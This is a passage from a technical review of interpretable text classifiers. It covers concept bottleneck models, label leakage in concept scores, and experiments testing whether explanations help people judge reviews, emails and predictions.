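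The second row is more informative about where the evidence is. Without the highlighted passages, the basic model loses 0.4 points of accuracy and the other loses nothing, so the remaining 96% of the text must contain enough to learn the task almost as well. A report probably names the organ in several places, such as the description of the specimen and the final diagnosis, and a specialist doesn't need to highlight them all. Macro-F1 falls by 1.4 and 1.8 points, so the highlighted passages seem to matter more for rare sites, where the model has fewer examples to learn from.

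This result has limits too. The models in the second row also read full reports in the test, including passages like those missing from their training texts. The number of shortened reports equals the number of rationales, which suggests the researchers removed one passage at a time. A report with two highlighted passages would then have kept one of them.

If several passages each point to the label, as in these reports and in long film reviews, a selector can discard most of them and the classifier may stay accurate. The rationale is then one of several sufficient reasons, so a doctor who finds an error in it can't conclude that the prediction would change. If the label depends on several passages together, a classifier that sees only a short rationale will lose accuracy. The clinical results point mainly to the first case.

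Metzner and colleagues also used the rationales as extra training examples. Adding all 96,679 available for training raised the basic model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. With phrase attention, adding the rationales raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.4%, and adding the reports raised it to 90.8%. They recommend that anyone who mainly wants accuracy pay specialists to label more reports rather than to highlight passages in reports already labelled.

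## Experiments with classifiers that predict from named concepts

A select-then-predict model shows which words reached the classifier, but not how the classifier used them. In a concept bottleneck, the classifier receives only scores for named properties, such as "reports company earnings" or "complains about the price", and adds them up with learned weights. It works like the earlier linear classifiers on readable features, except that the features are measured by a neural network instead of a fixed rule. No word list covers every way of complaining about a price, but a large language model recognises most of them.

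Concept bottlenecks come from image classification, where experts originally chose the concepts and people labelled every training image with them. For text, researchers mostly let language models propose the concepts and often use another network to score each text on them. This reduces the human work enough to make comparisons with opaque classifiers on ordinary benchmarks practical, but it also raises doubts about whether the scores measure the named concepts.

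### From a news item to a label

For example, a classifier might have to file the headline "Chip maker's profit doubles on demand for faster phones" under Business or Sci/Tech. The network first scores each concept from 0 to 1, and a linear layer then adds up the scores using separate weights for each class. The numbers below are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight, Business | Weight, Sci/Tech | Adds to Business | Adds to Sci/Tech |
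|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports company earnings | 0.9 | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Describes a technical product | 0.8 | −0.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| Mentions share prices | 0.1 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Names a sports team | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | +2.5 | +1.5 |

With only these two classes, softmax gives Business a probability of 0.73. An editor can see that the earnings score determined the label. If she thinks the item is about phones and sets the earnings score to zero, the totals become −0.2 for Business and +2.4 for Sci/Tech, and the label changes to Sci/Tech with a probability of 0.93. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It works because the text affects the label only through the scores.

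### Concepts that GPT-4 proposes and scores

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, automated the whole procedure. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts. In each of 30 rounds, the program gives GPT-4 training texts that the current classifier gets wrong, and GPT-4 proposes a concept to tell them apart. For example, a classifier that uses only "atmosphere" and "food quality" can't distinguish a three-star review that praises both but criticizes the short menu from a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 might then propose "menu variety". The program keeps the new concept if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts by more than a set margin.

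GPT-4 answers one question per concept about each text, such as what the reviewer says about the menu. The program turns each answer into +1, −1 or 0, and a linear layer predicts the label from these numbers. Most datasets had 250 training texts and 250 test texts. The table gives accuracy on the nine datasets with classes rather than numerical ratings. In the table, "GPT-4" means that the same language model predicts the label directly after seeing up to ten examples.

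| Dataset | Naive Bayes | DeBERTa | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 64.0 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 68.4 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| Sentiment of poems | 60.4 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 36.8 | 51.2 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| AG News | 71.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Patents | 28.2 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 46.4 |
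| Purpose of citations | 51.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| Fake news | 41.9 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 | 75.5 |
| Partisan news | 66.8 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 80.4 |

On film and product reviews, the bottleneck is about as accurate as GPT-4, differing by one film sentence and two Amazon reviews out of 250. On AG News, however, it scores about five points below GPT-4, and on fake news nine points below GPT-4 and almost 20 below the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On poems it scores 17 points above GPT-4, probably because its linear layer was trained on all the labelled poems and so learned how that dataset uses its labels, while GPT-4 was given only ten.

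The bottleneck's lead over the smaller models is less informative because they were trained on so few texts. Under these conditions, Naive Bayes reaches 64% on film review sentences, whereas in the earlier benchmarks a linear SVM trained on the full dataset reached 76% and RoBERTa reached 89%. Much of the bottleneck's advantage therefore comes from GPT-4's prior training.

Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment suits the design because it splits into parts that hardly affect each other. Good food and good service, for example, each raise a rating. Whether a claim is false may depend on when it was made, and a weighted sum of separate scores can't express that. Sums over single words have the same limitation with "not good", but here the interaction is between concepts.

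### Automatic scoring and a correction that uses the label

Putting hundreds of questions about every text to a language model soon becomes impractical. DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, and scoring them all on 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, replaced the calls with a cheaper procedure, CB-LLM:

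- ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, which takes one query per class.
- A sentence-embedding model turns every text and every concept into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text.
- A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different class from the text's true label.
- RoBERTa learns to reproduce the corrected scores from the text alone.
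- A linear layer learns to predict the class from RoBERTa's scores, with a penalty that makes most of its weights zero.

The table gives accuracy. For the comparison with concepts from a language model, Llama 3 scored 1,000 texts per dataset using methods modelled on the Text Bottleneck Model and a related design.

| Classifier | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
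| CB-LLM | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concepts scored by Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

With the correction, CB-LLM comes within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on every dataset and slightly beats it on two. Without the correction, it loses four or five points on three of the datasets.

Sun and colleagues describe the step as repairing inaccurate scores, but it also puts the true label into the training targets. The chip maker's headline is labelled Business, so the correction would keep its score for company earnings and set its score for describing a technical product to zero, even though the headline mentions phones. RoBERTa would therefore learn to give a high score for technical products only when the text as a whole looks like Sci/Tech. AG News has 216 concepts for four classes, about 54 per class. If RoBERTa learned its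 targets perfectly, all the nonzero scores for a text would belong to a single class, and the linear layer would only have to pick that class.

The uncorrected version is probably a better guide to what the named concepts can do. On SST-2 it scores 90.1%, about ten points higher than the linear SVMs in the earlier benchmarks, so the concepts capture much of what word counts miss in short reviews. On AG News it is slightly less accurate than those SVMs.

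### Features that a language model writes and revises

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used only ten yes-or-no features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the features and checked every text for them, and a logistic regression learned their weights. Claude Haiku then received the classification errors, the share of texts in each class that had each feature, and the change in accuracy when a feature was missing. It kept the useful features and rewrote the others, for up to 15 rounds. On AG News, one resulting feature was the presence of sports terminology, such as athletes' names and team abbreviations. On an emotion task, Claude Haiku replaced "Presence of exclamation marks", which occurred with many emotions, with a feature about concrete threats, which suggest anger.

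The emotion task used a seven-class version of GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments. The revised features reached 41.0%, compared with 31.3% for TF-IDF and 38.7% for Claude Haiku choosing the emotion directly. On AG News they reached 81.3%, slightly below the first draft of the features (82.7%) and far below the direct method (89.7%). A language model needs only the names of the news topics to classify the articles, whereas the boundaries between emotions in a dataset depend partly on its labelling scheme.

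These experiments are small. Each figure averages three splits with about 100 test texts each, so the 2.3-point lead over the direct method on GoEmotions comes to two or three texts per split. TF-IDF was trained on only 400 texts, and on the full AG News dataset it exceeds 90%.

Butler and colleagues also tested credit files written out as text. The direct method was right 50.7% of the time because it called most applicants risky, while the method using the ten features was right 69.0% of the time. A language model can apparently answer simple questions about a file even when it can't judge the file as a whole, and the linear layer can learn how much weight to give each answer.

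### Where the accuracy gap remains

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, learn the concepts during training instead of fixing a list in advance. They attach a small module to each of several transformer layers. The module reduces every token's vector to a short list of concept scores, and a gate between 0 and 1 can suppress any score for a particular token. Attention pooling combines the tokens' scores, and each label has its own weights over the layers and over the concepts. Penalties in training favour few active concepts with little overlap. Afterwards, they use language models to name the concepts from the phrases and texts that activate each concept most.

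The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On AG News, RoBERTa scores 0.948, CB-LLM 0.945 and the best gated version 0.951, and these differences are about the same size as the variation between training runs. For toxic comments, the F1 for the main label falls from 0.716 to 0.708. On GoEmotions with all 28 labels, the loss is much larger.

| Classifier on GoEmotions | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
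| RoBERTa | 52.3 | 60.3 |
| Gated concepts, trained end to end | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| The same modules without the concept penalties | 45.1 | 56.1 |
| Gated concepts on a frozen, already adapted RoBERTa | 50.9 | 60.2 |

The end-to-end version scores 6.4 points lower in macro-F1 but only 3.3 lower in micro-F1, because performance drops mostly on rare labels. These labels probably have too few examples for the model to learn concepts specific to them, so it has to predict them from concepts learned for common emotions. Removing the penalties does not help, so they are not the cause of the drop.

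The model in the last row recovers most of the lost accuracy. RoBERTa first learns the task as usual, and the concept modules then learn to read its frozen layers. Those layers already encode much of the answer, so the concept scores may describe the network's decision rather than the evidence for it. Ranjbar and colleagues present this version as a way to audit an existing classifier, and they don't treat its accuracy as proof that a model can learn through concepts without becoming less accurate.

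Giving the classifier opaque vectors as well as concepts is another way to find out what the concepts miss. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, did this for hate speech and for counter speech, meaning replies that oppose it. Their concepts are adjectives that social scientists chose, and a language model estimates how well each adjective fits a post. With only these estimates, the classifier had an average macro-F1 of 0.69 on five datasets and beat the most recent published results on four. Adding a transformer's vectors improved performance by 1.8% on average, so the adjectives missed a little useful information.

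### How few concepts are enough

CB-LLM uses between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, which is a lot to read. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an even larger pool and keeps only the concepts a task needs. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector of a language model as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. The teacher is an opaque classifier trained on the same language model.

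In each round, the program finds the texts on which the concept classifier differs most from the teacher. It then looks for words that affect the teacher's predictions but not the concept classifier's, and collects the dictionary features that are active on those words. The program adds whichever of these features best accounts for the remaining difference. It stops when the two classifiers are about equally accurate or when new features no longer help.

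On AG News, an average of 94 concepts gave an accuracy of 90.4%, within 0.2 points of the teacher and equal to a linear classifier using 31,477 dictionary features. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, 100 concepts gave 76.0%, which matched the teacher and was more than two points better than the linear classifier using 25,893 features.

The teacher is weak on AG News, where RoBERTa reaches about 95% and a linear SVM on words about 92%. The experiment therefore shows that a few dozen concepts per task can replace one particular opaque classifier, but not that they match the best one. With a weaker teacher that took its answer from a language model's next-word prediction, the selected concepts reached only 70.5%. Stammer and colleagues also point out that the method copies a teacher's shortcuts, though a person has a better chance of spotting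 a shortcut among 94 concepts than among thousands.

### Scores that carry hidden information

Suppose two reviews both mention a price, and the correct score for "mentions a price" is 0.90 in each. If training rewards correct labels, the network may learn to output 0.91 when the review is favourable and 0.89 when it isn't. A person who reads either number learns only that the review mentions a price, but a linear layer with a large enough weight can use the difference to recover the label. This is called leakage, and it makes a bottleneck more accurate but makes its explanations false.

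Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it for each concept as

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here c is the correct score, ĉ is the network's score and y is the label. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before either score is known. If favourable and unfavourable reviews mention prices equally often, I(c; y) is 0. If the second decimal of ĉ also always reveals the label, I(ĉ; y) equals H(y) and leakage is 1.

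Early in the training of a network that sorted news into four topics, the scores for "athletic performance" differed clearly between articles on food, music and technology, although none of those topics has much to do with athletics.

The table compares several ways to train a bottleneck on AG News using the text encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

| Training method | Accuracy | Leakage |
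|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 90.6 | – |
| Concepts and labels together (Label-free) | 91.0 | 0.212 |
| Together, with a temporary bypass (CT-CBM) | 91.0 | 0.244 |
| Concepts and labels separately | 86.6 | 0.028 |
| Together, with a leakage penalty and curves (f-CBM) | 90.6 | 0.005 |

When the two parts learn separately, the concept detector never receives the labels, and the final layer learns from the correct scores. Leakage nearly disappears, and accuracy falls by four points. Some of the accuracy of the first two bottlenecks therefore probably came from leakage. The rest of the drop may occur because the final layer learns from correct scores but has to use the detector's imperfect scores in the test.

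The last method, f-CBM, recovers the four points. It penalises leakage during training and replaces each weight in the final layer with a curve, so that a concept can, for example, stop adding to the total once its score is high enough. A person can still inspect the curves one at a time. The result is encouraging, though the opaque network it matches is four points less accurate than RoBERTa. The leakage measure also examines one concept at a time, so it could miss information about the label that is spread over a hundred scores. In addition, the penalty trains the network to reduce nearly the same quantity that the table reports.

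Interventions, which replace wrong concept scores with correct ones, offer a more independent test. They should improve the predictions if the scores measure the concepts they are named after, but worsen them if the final layer relies on other information hidden in the scores, because the replacement erases it. Moreau and colleagues tried this on news articles with pictures. As they corrected more concepts, accuracy rose consistently with f-CBM and fell with CT-CBM. However, embedding models computed the "correct" scores as similarities, so the test shows agreement with those models rather than with people.

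A Text Bottleneck Model's scores leave less room for leakage because they can take only three values, but a concept may simply restate the label. Three of the paper's authors judged the concepts on six datasets and found that 15% did this, while 25% nearly repeated an earlier concept. On Yelp, the error fell sharply when the model added the concept "customer recommendation", which is almost the same as the star rating, so citing it is accurate but doesn't help explain why a review is favourable.

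### Names that do not match the measurement

A bottleneck can be accurate even if its concept names are meaningless. Let h be a network's vector for an input. If one linear layer W₁ computes the concept scores and another, W₂, computes the class totals, then

W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h

and the two layers amount to a single linear layer on h. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed the consequence with pictures from 100 classes. Bottlenecks of this form were more than 85% accurate even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues recommend a non-linear step in the network that computes the scores, which prevents the layers from merging.

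*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why random scores can work so well. Suppose the useful part of h consists of two numbers, a and b, and a bottleneck outputs 2a + b as its "price" score and a − 3b as its "taste" score. Neither score has anything to do with its name, but together they determine a and b exactly, because a = (3 × price + taste)/7 and b = (price − 2 × taste)/7. If there are at least as many random scores as independent numbers in h, a classifier can usually recover the useful part of h, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right.

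Both studies concern images, but the algebra applies to any vector, including one computed from a text. CB-LLM sets negative scores to zero, so its layers don't merge exactly, but a few hundred continuous scores can still hold a great deal of information about a text. A design with ten yes-or-no answers can't hold as much, because they allow only 1,024 combinations. Two answers could still encode four news topics, so a short list limits the problem but doesn't rule it out.

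Researchers can also compare a concept's name with the texts that activate it. When people rated how well concepts fitted their highest-scoring texts, CB-LLM's concepts averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the concepts scored by Llama 3. On SST-2, both were rated 3.5. A concept that responds to a whole class can still do well in this test, because its top texts may be clear examples of both the class and the concept.

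When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, its prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model detected a complaint about price in 79% of them. In the other 21%, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" score had been measuring something else.

Stammer and colleagues measured how well descriptions of concepts match the concepts' activity. One language model described each concept from its most active documents, and another used only the description to predict how active the concept would be in new documents. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for the 94 concepts selected for AG News, compared with 0.33 for the full dictionary. A correlation of 0.47 means that the descriptions account for only about 22% of the variation in activity.

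Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random errors in the concept scores used for training can cancel out, while a systematic error, such as always scoring "sky" and "clouds" together, teaches the network the wrong concept. An embedding model that gave high scores for "overpriced" to every review about prices, including those that praise good value, would have the same effect.

### Concept detectors that nobody can read

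Even when a concept is correctly named, the editor can see that the chip maker's headline scored 0.9 for company earnings but not how the network arrived at that score. In this respect a concept score is less transparent than a word count, which anyone can recompute.

The usual reply is that a person can check a result without following the computation that produced it. A reader can tell from a review whether it praises the food, for example, and in a Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 quotes the passage that supports each score. Ludan and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the same concepts that GPT-4 had scored. For the median concept, GPT-4 agreed with the workers 89% of the time on restaurant reviews and 55% of the time on fake news. One fake-news concept was whether the article's facts could be verified, which GPT-4 scored without access to any outside source.

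This reply therefore works best for concepts that people can judge easily. These also seem to be the concepts on which bottlenecks lose little accuracy. Random checks can also miss a systematic fault. If an angry tone lowers a review's "food quality" score, the score will be wrong mainly for angry customers who liked the food, and a sample of 50 reviews might include none of them.

The readable last step can still expose problems in the data. On SNLI, the Text Bottleneck Model gave weight to concepts such as "premise verification", which concern only one of the two sentences. Entailment depends on both sentences, so these weights pointed to a known flaw in the dataset that would have been much harder to notice in DeBERTa.

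Ablation tests check whether a prediction depends on the concepts that appear to support it. Ranjbar and colleagues calculated each concept's contribution to a label, set the ten largest contributions to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing ten concepts at random. On GoEmotions, the label's probability fell by an average of 0.28 when the top ten were removed and 0.001 when a random ten were. For toxic comments, the falls were 0.35 and 0.003.

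Part of this contrast is arithmetic. The score for a label is a sum, so removing its largest positive terms must lower it unless the weights on the layers shift to compensate. In the toxicity model, ten concepts carry 96% of the total activity, so a random selection mostly removes inactive concepts. On GoEmotions, modules trained without any concept penalties showed an even larger fall of 0.37. The test confirms that the classifier uses these scores, but Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the scores have clear meanings.

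They also tested whether people could use the concept layer to control a trained model. Keeping the toxicity network fixed, they trained multipliers for its concept scores to make it less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Changing the identity mentioned in a comment then moved the toxicity score about half as much as before, and F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698. However, the program chose the multipliers without using the concepts' names, so a moderator who relied on the names to decide what to suppress might do better or worse.

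### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a general language model that the company Guide Labs trained with a concept layer from the start. Its library has more than 33,000 concepts, and each output score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, concepts the model discovers without human labels, and a residual. Over a thousandfold range of training compute, larger models predicted the known concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual, while the penalty for using a concept layer stayed small and fixed. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so its deficit reflects shorter training as well as the concepts. These results are good evidence against the idea that the penalty must grow with model size. They are weaker evidence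 about text classification, because the scaling experiments measured how well models predict missing or next words, not how well they separate 28 emotions or recognise rare labels. The claim that interpretability rises with capability also rests on Guide Labs' own measures, and a prediction that depends mainly on discovered concepts could score well on some of them without giving a reader an understandable reason for the prediction.

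## Experiments with people who read the explanations

People usually accept a less accurate classifier because someone will use its explanations, perhaps to catch its mistakes or to learn what it found in the data. Tests that delete words or concepts can't show whether explanations help people do these things, because nobody reads the explanations in those tests. Other researchers have given people texts to judge, with and without explanations, and counted the correct answers.

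### Judging hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, a task that people do badly. The dataset has 800 TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 reviews by paid writers who imagined a stay. A linear SVM on word counts labelled 87% of the test reviews correctly. Lai and Tan divided 720 online workers into nine groups of 80, and each worker judged 20 reviews after three practice ones.

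| Help shown with each review | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one of each kind | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The ten words with the largest weights were highlighted, with darker shades for larger weights. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Without the predicted label, these highlights raised accuracy only slightly above the 51.1% of unaided workers.

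Adding highlights to the label raised accuracy by almost 11 points, but workers may have become more willing to accept the labels rather than better at understanding the texts. A worker who accepted every label would have scored 87%, so anything that made workers accept more labels also made them more accurate. Workers accepted 73.4% of the labels even with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, both significantly more than with the label alone.

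With the real highlights, workers were only slightly more likely to reject a label when it was wrong. They accepted 78.7% of the labels and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

Lai and Tan also gave some groups false statements about the classifier's accuracy. Workers who were told that it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, accepted more of its labels than workers who were told nothing. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was right 5 out of 10 times.

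### Highlights from a linear SVM and from BERT

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people what the classifier had learned. They ran three experiments on the same reviews, each with 480 workers in six groups. In the first, workers took a short tutorial and then judged reviews without help. Some read guidelines, for example that invented reviews contain more superlatives and mention husbands and holidays more often. Others studied ten reviews with the important words highlighted.

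According to slides from the researchers' talk, accuracy was 54.6% without a tutorial, 60.4% after the guidelines, and 59.2% after a tutorial that combined guidelines and examples. The combined tutorial was not significantly better than no tutorial, although about 90% of the workers who took it called it useful.

The third experiment compared a simple classifier, an SVM, with a deep one, BERT. Workers saw the ten most important words according to the SVM's weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention, but not the predicted label. Half of the groups first took a tutorial made from examples with the same kind of highlights.

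| Source of highlights | Classifier's accuracy | Workers, no tutorial | Workers, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 86.3% | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, LIME | 90.9% | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT, attention | 90.9% | 54.1% | 58.2% |

BERT was 4.6 points more accurate than the SVM, but workers did 5 to 8 points better with the SVM's highlights than with LIME's. This is the most direct evidence that a less accurate classifier can be more useful to the person making the final decision. But workers in every group were much less accurate than either classifier.

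The SVM's advantage may come from its fixed weights. A word such as "Chicago" that suggests an invented review in the tutorial has the same weight in every later review, whereas its importance to BERT can change with the context. Lai, Liu and Tan also cite the earlier comparison by Lai, Cai and Tan, in which the SVM's important words came from a smaller set.

Another possible explanation for most of attention's shortfall in accuracy is that its highlights didn't show which class each word supported. The SVM and LIME highlights were green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive", but attention weights have no sign, so their highlights had only one colour. In the second experiment, Lai, Liu and Tan showed some workers the SVM's highlights in a single colour. Accuracy after a tutorial was 57.8%, about the same as with attention, compared with 70.7% for two colours.

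Workers could also get clues to the hidden label from the two colours. One review in the study had seven red words and three green ones, and a worker could have answered "deceptive" by counting the words of each colour. Counting should work better for the SVM, because its prediction is a sum of these weights, while LIME only approximates BERT. Part of the SVM's advantage may therefore come from revealing its prediction more clearly.

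Workers may have had to rely on such cues because the words made little sense to them. "Chicago" is a sign of an invented review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. The highlights don't show this reason. In a preliminary study with 16 students, all 12 who saw highlighted examples were confused about why those words mattered.

### Guessing what the classifier will predict

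In other experiments, people guess the classifier's output instead of judging the text. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, collected 15,300 such guesses about a small neural network. The network classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and newsgroup posts as coming from a Christian or an atheist group. Workers read each text with its most important words highlighted and knew that the network could be wrong.

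The table gives the share of correct guesses with ten highlighted words, averaged over both predicted classes. "Deletion" is the leave-one-out measure.

| Highlighted words | Film reviews, network right | Film reviews, network wrong | Newsgroups, network right | Newsgroups, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 47% | 66% | 51% |
| LIME | 90% | 80% | 79% | 67% |
| Deletion | 92% | 81% | 73% | 74% |
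| Gradients | 91% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The texts that the network misclassified are the better test of the explanations, because a worker can guess the network's label for a correctly classified text by judging the text and ignoring the highlights. To guess the label of a misclassified text, the worker has to learn from the highlights that the network made a mistake. With deletion, 81% of the guesses about misclassified film reviews were correct.

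People can score well on this task even if the explanation wouldn't help them judge texts. A note reading only "the network predicts positive" would let them guess perfectly, but it would give them no reason to accept or reject the prediction. To catch an error, a person must also know the right label, which Nguyen's workers did not have to give.

Faithful highlights sometimes misled the workers. The network classified one unfavourable film review as favourable partly because it contained "quentin" and "clint", names it had learned to associate with praise. Most workers guessed "unfavourable". They had no way of knowing that the network treated the highlighted names as favourable.

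Nguyen also compared the guesses with deletion tests like those used to measure comprehensiveness. The correlations were moderate at best, and the highest was 0.37, for favourable film reviews that the network had labelled unfavourable. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation had the opposite sign from the one expected. A high score on a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that people can use an explanation.

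In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) hid the explanations during the test so that participants couldn't read the answer from them. The 173 participants practised on 20 hotel reviews and took the test on 10 others. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the review's opinion of the hotel. They could see the classifier's response to each edit. The table gives the results for BERT.

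| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in BERT's confidence in the test | Labels reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

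No explanation significantly improved the guesses. This was also true of a logistic regression, where people guessed correctly 53.1% of the time without its weights and 54.5% with them. So after 20 examples, people could hardly predict even a classifier that is readable in principle, probably because they can't add up dozens of weights in their heads.

Editing a text requires less knowledge of the model, since a person only has to know a few words that matter. When people had seen the logistic regression's weights during practice, their edits lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 points when they had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, although their interval for it, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

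The clearest gain came from a linear classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. When given its 20 strongest words for each class, people reversed BERT's label more than twice as often as without any explanation. The classifier agreed with BERT on only 88% of new reviews, so by Rudin's argument it should not be trusted to explain any single decision. A general description of a network can still teach people something useful even if it is sometimes wrong, though the same list of words would also help a writer of fake reviews avoid detection.

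### Accepting wrong predictions because they come with reasons

In the hotel experiments, the classifiers were so much better than people that people would have done best to accept every prediction. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help people. In every one, the AI alone did better than the person with the AI. They argue that explanations should be tested where the person and the AI are about equally accurate, because people then gain only if they know when to disagree with the AI.

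In this experiment, 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer reviews or book reviews, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone. But showing explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence in its answer. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

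Even faithful explanations can cause this problem. In a pilot study with 150 workers, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words according to the real weights of a logistic regression, and the explanations made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. If a beer review starts with praise but ends with a complaint, and only the praise is highlighted, a reader may stop before the complaint. The highlights correctly show what led to the label, but they make the label look better supported than it is.

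Highlighting the evidence for both labels reduced this effect in the pilot, presumably because it drew attention to the complaint. But it also made people less accurate overall than highlighting the evidence for the predicted label alone. In the main study, the researchers highlighted the evidence for both labels only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

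### Concepts for spotting phishing emails

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran one experiment with text and one with pictures of birds. In the text experiment, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The classifier, a concept bottleneck model, used six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request", three for each class. One group worked without the classifier's help, and another saw only its predicted label. A third group also saw which concepts it had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the prediction update.

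| Support | All emails | Emails the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – |
| Label | 81% | 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 68% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | – |

All three kinds of support helped, but their overall results did not differ significantly. The concepts raised accuracy by 13 points on the emails that the classifier got wrong, though the evidence for this is not strong (p = 0.047). This is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found with highlights. One reason may be that the screen always showed all six concepts, detected or not, so people could see what was missing as well as what supported the label.

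The experiment also exaggerates how often this benefit would arise. Bogani and colleagues chose emails so that the classifier got two out of every ten wrong, compared with fewer than 8% in the full test set. Based on the table, people were right on about 87% of the emails that the classifier got right, with or without concepts. If they performed the same way at the full test set's error rate, both groups would score about 85%, and the classifier alone would score 92%. However, the researchers chose difficult emails, so people might do better on ordinary ones.

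Being able to change the concepts did not help with emails. People changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones, which suggests that they partly understood what the option was for. But they were no more accurate on emails where they made a change, and 36% of the group never changed anything.

The bird experiment, with 342 people, had more encouraging results. Those who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label. Part of this difference may come from comparing the more engaged members of one group with everyone in the other. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard and can easily check the concepts. Many concepts in text, such as an "operational tone", are harder to check than a bird's striped chest.

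### Professionals, auditors and people affected by a decision

Most of these participants were online workers with a few minutes of practice. A content moderator or a hospital coder sees thousands of similar texts and might learn over months which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading the explanations. The physician who rated CAML's snippets judged whether they were informative, not whether they led to better coding. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people with dermatology expertise used a concept bottleneck, but it used images and had no group that worked without the AI.

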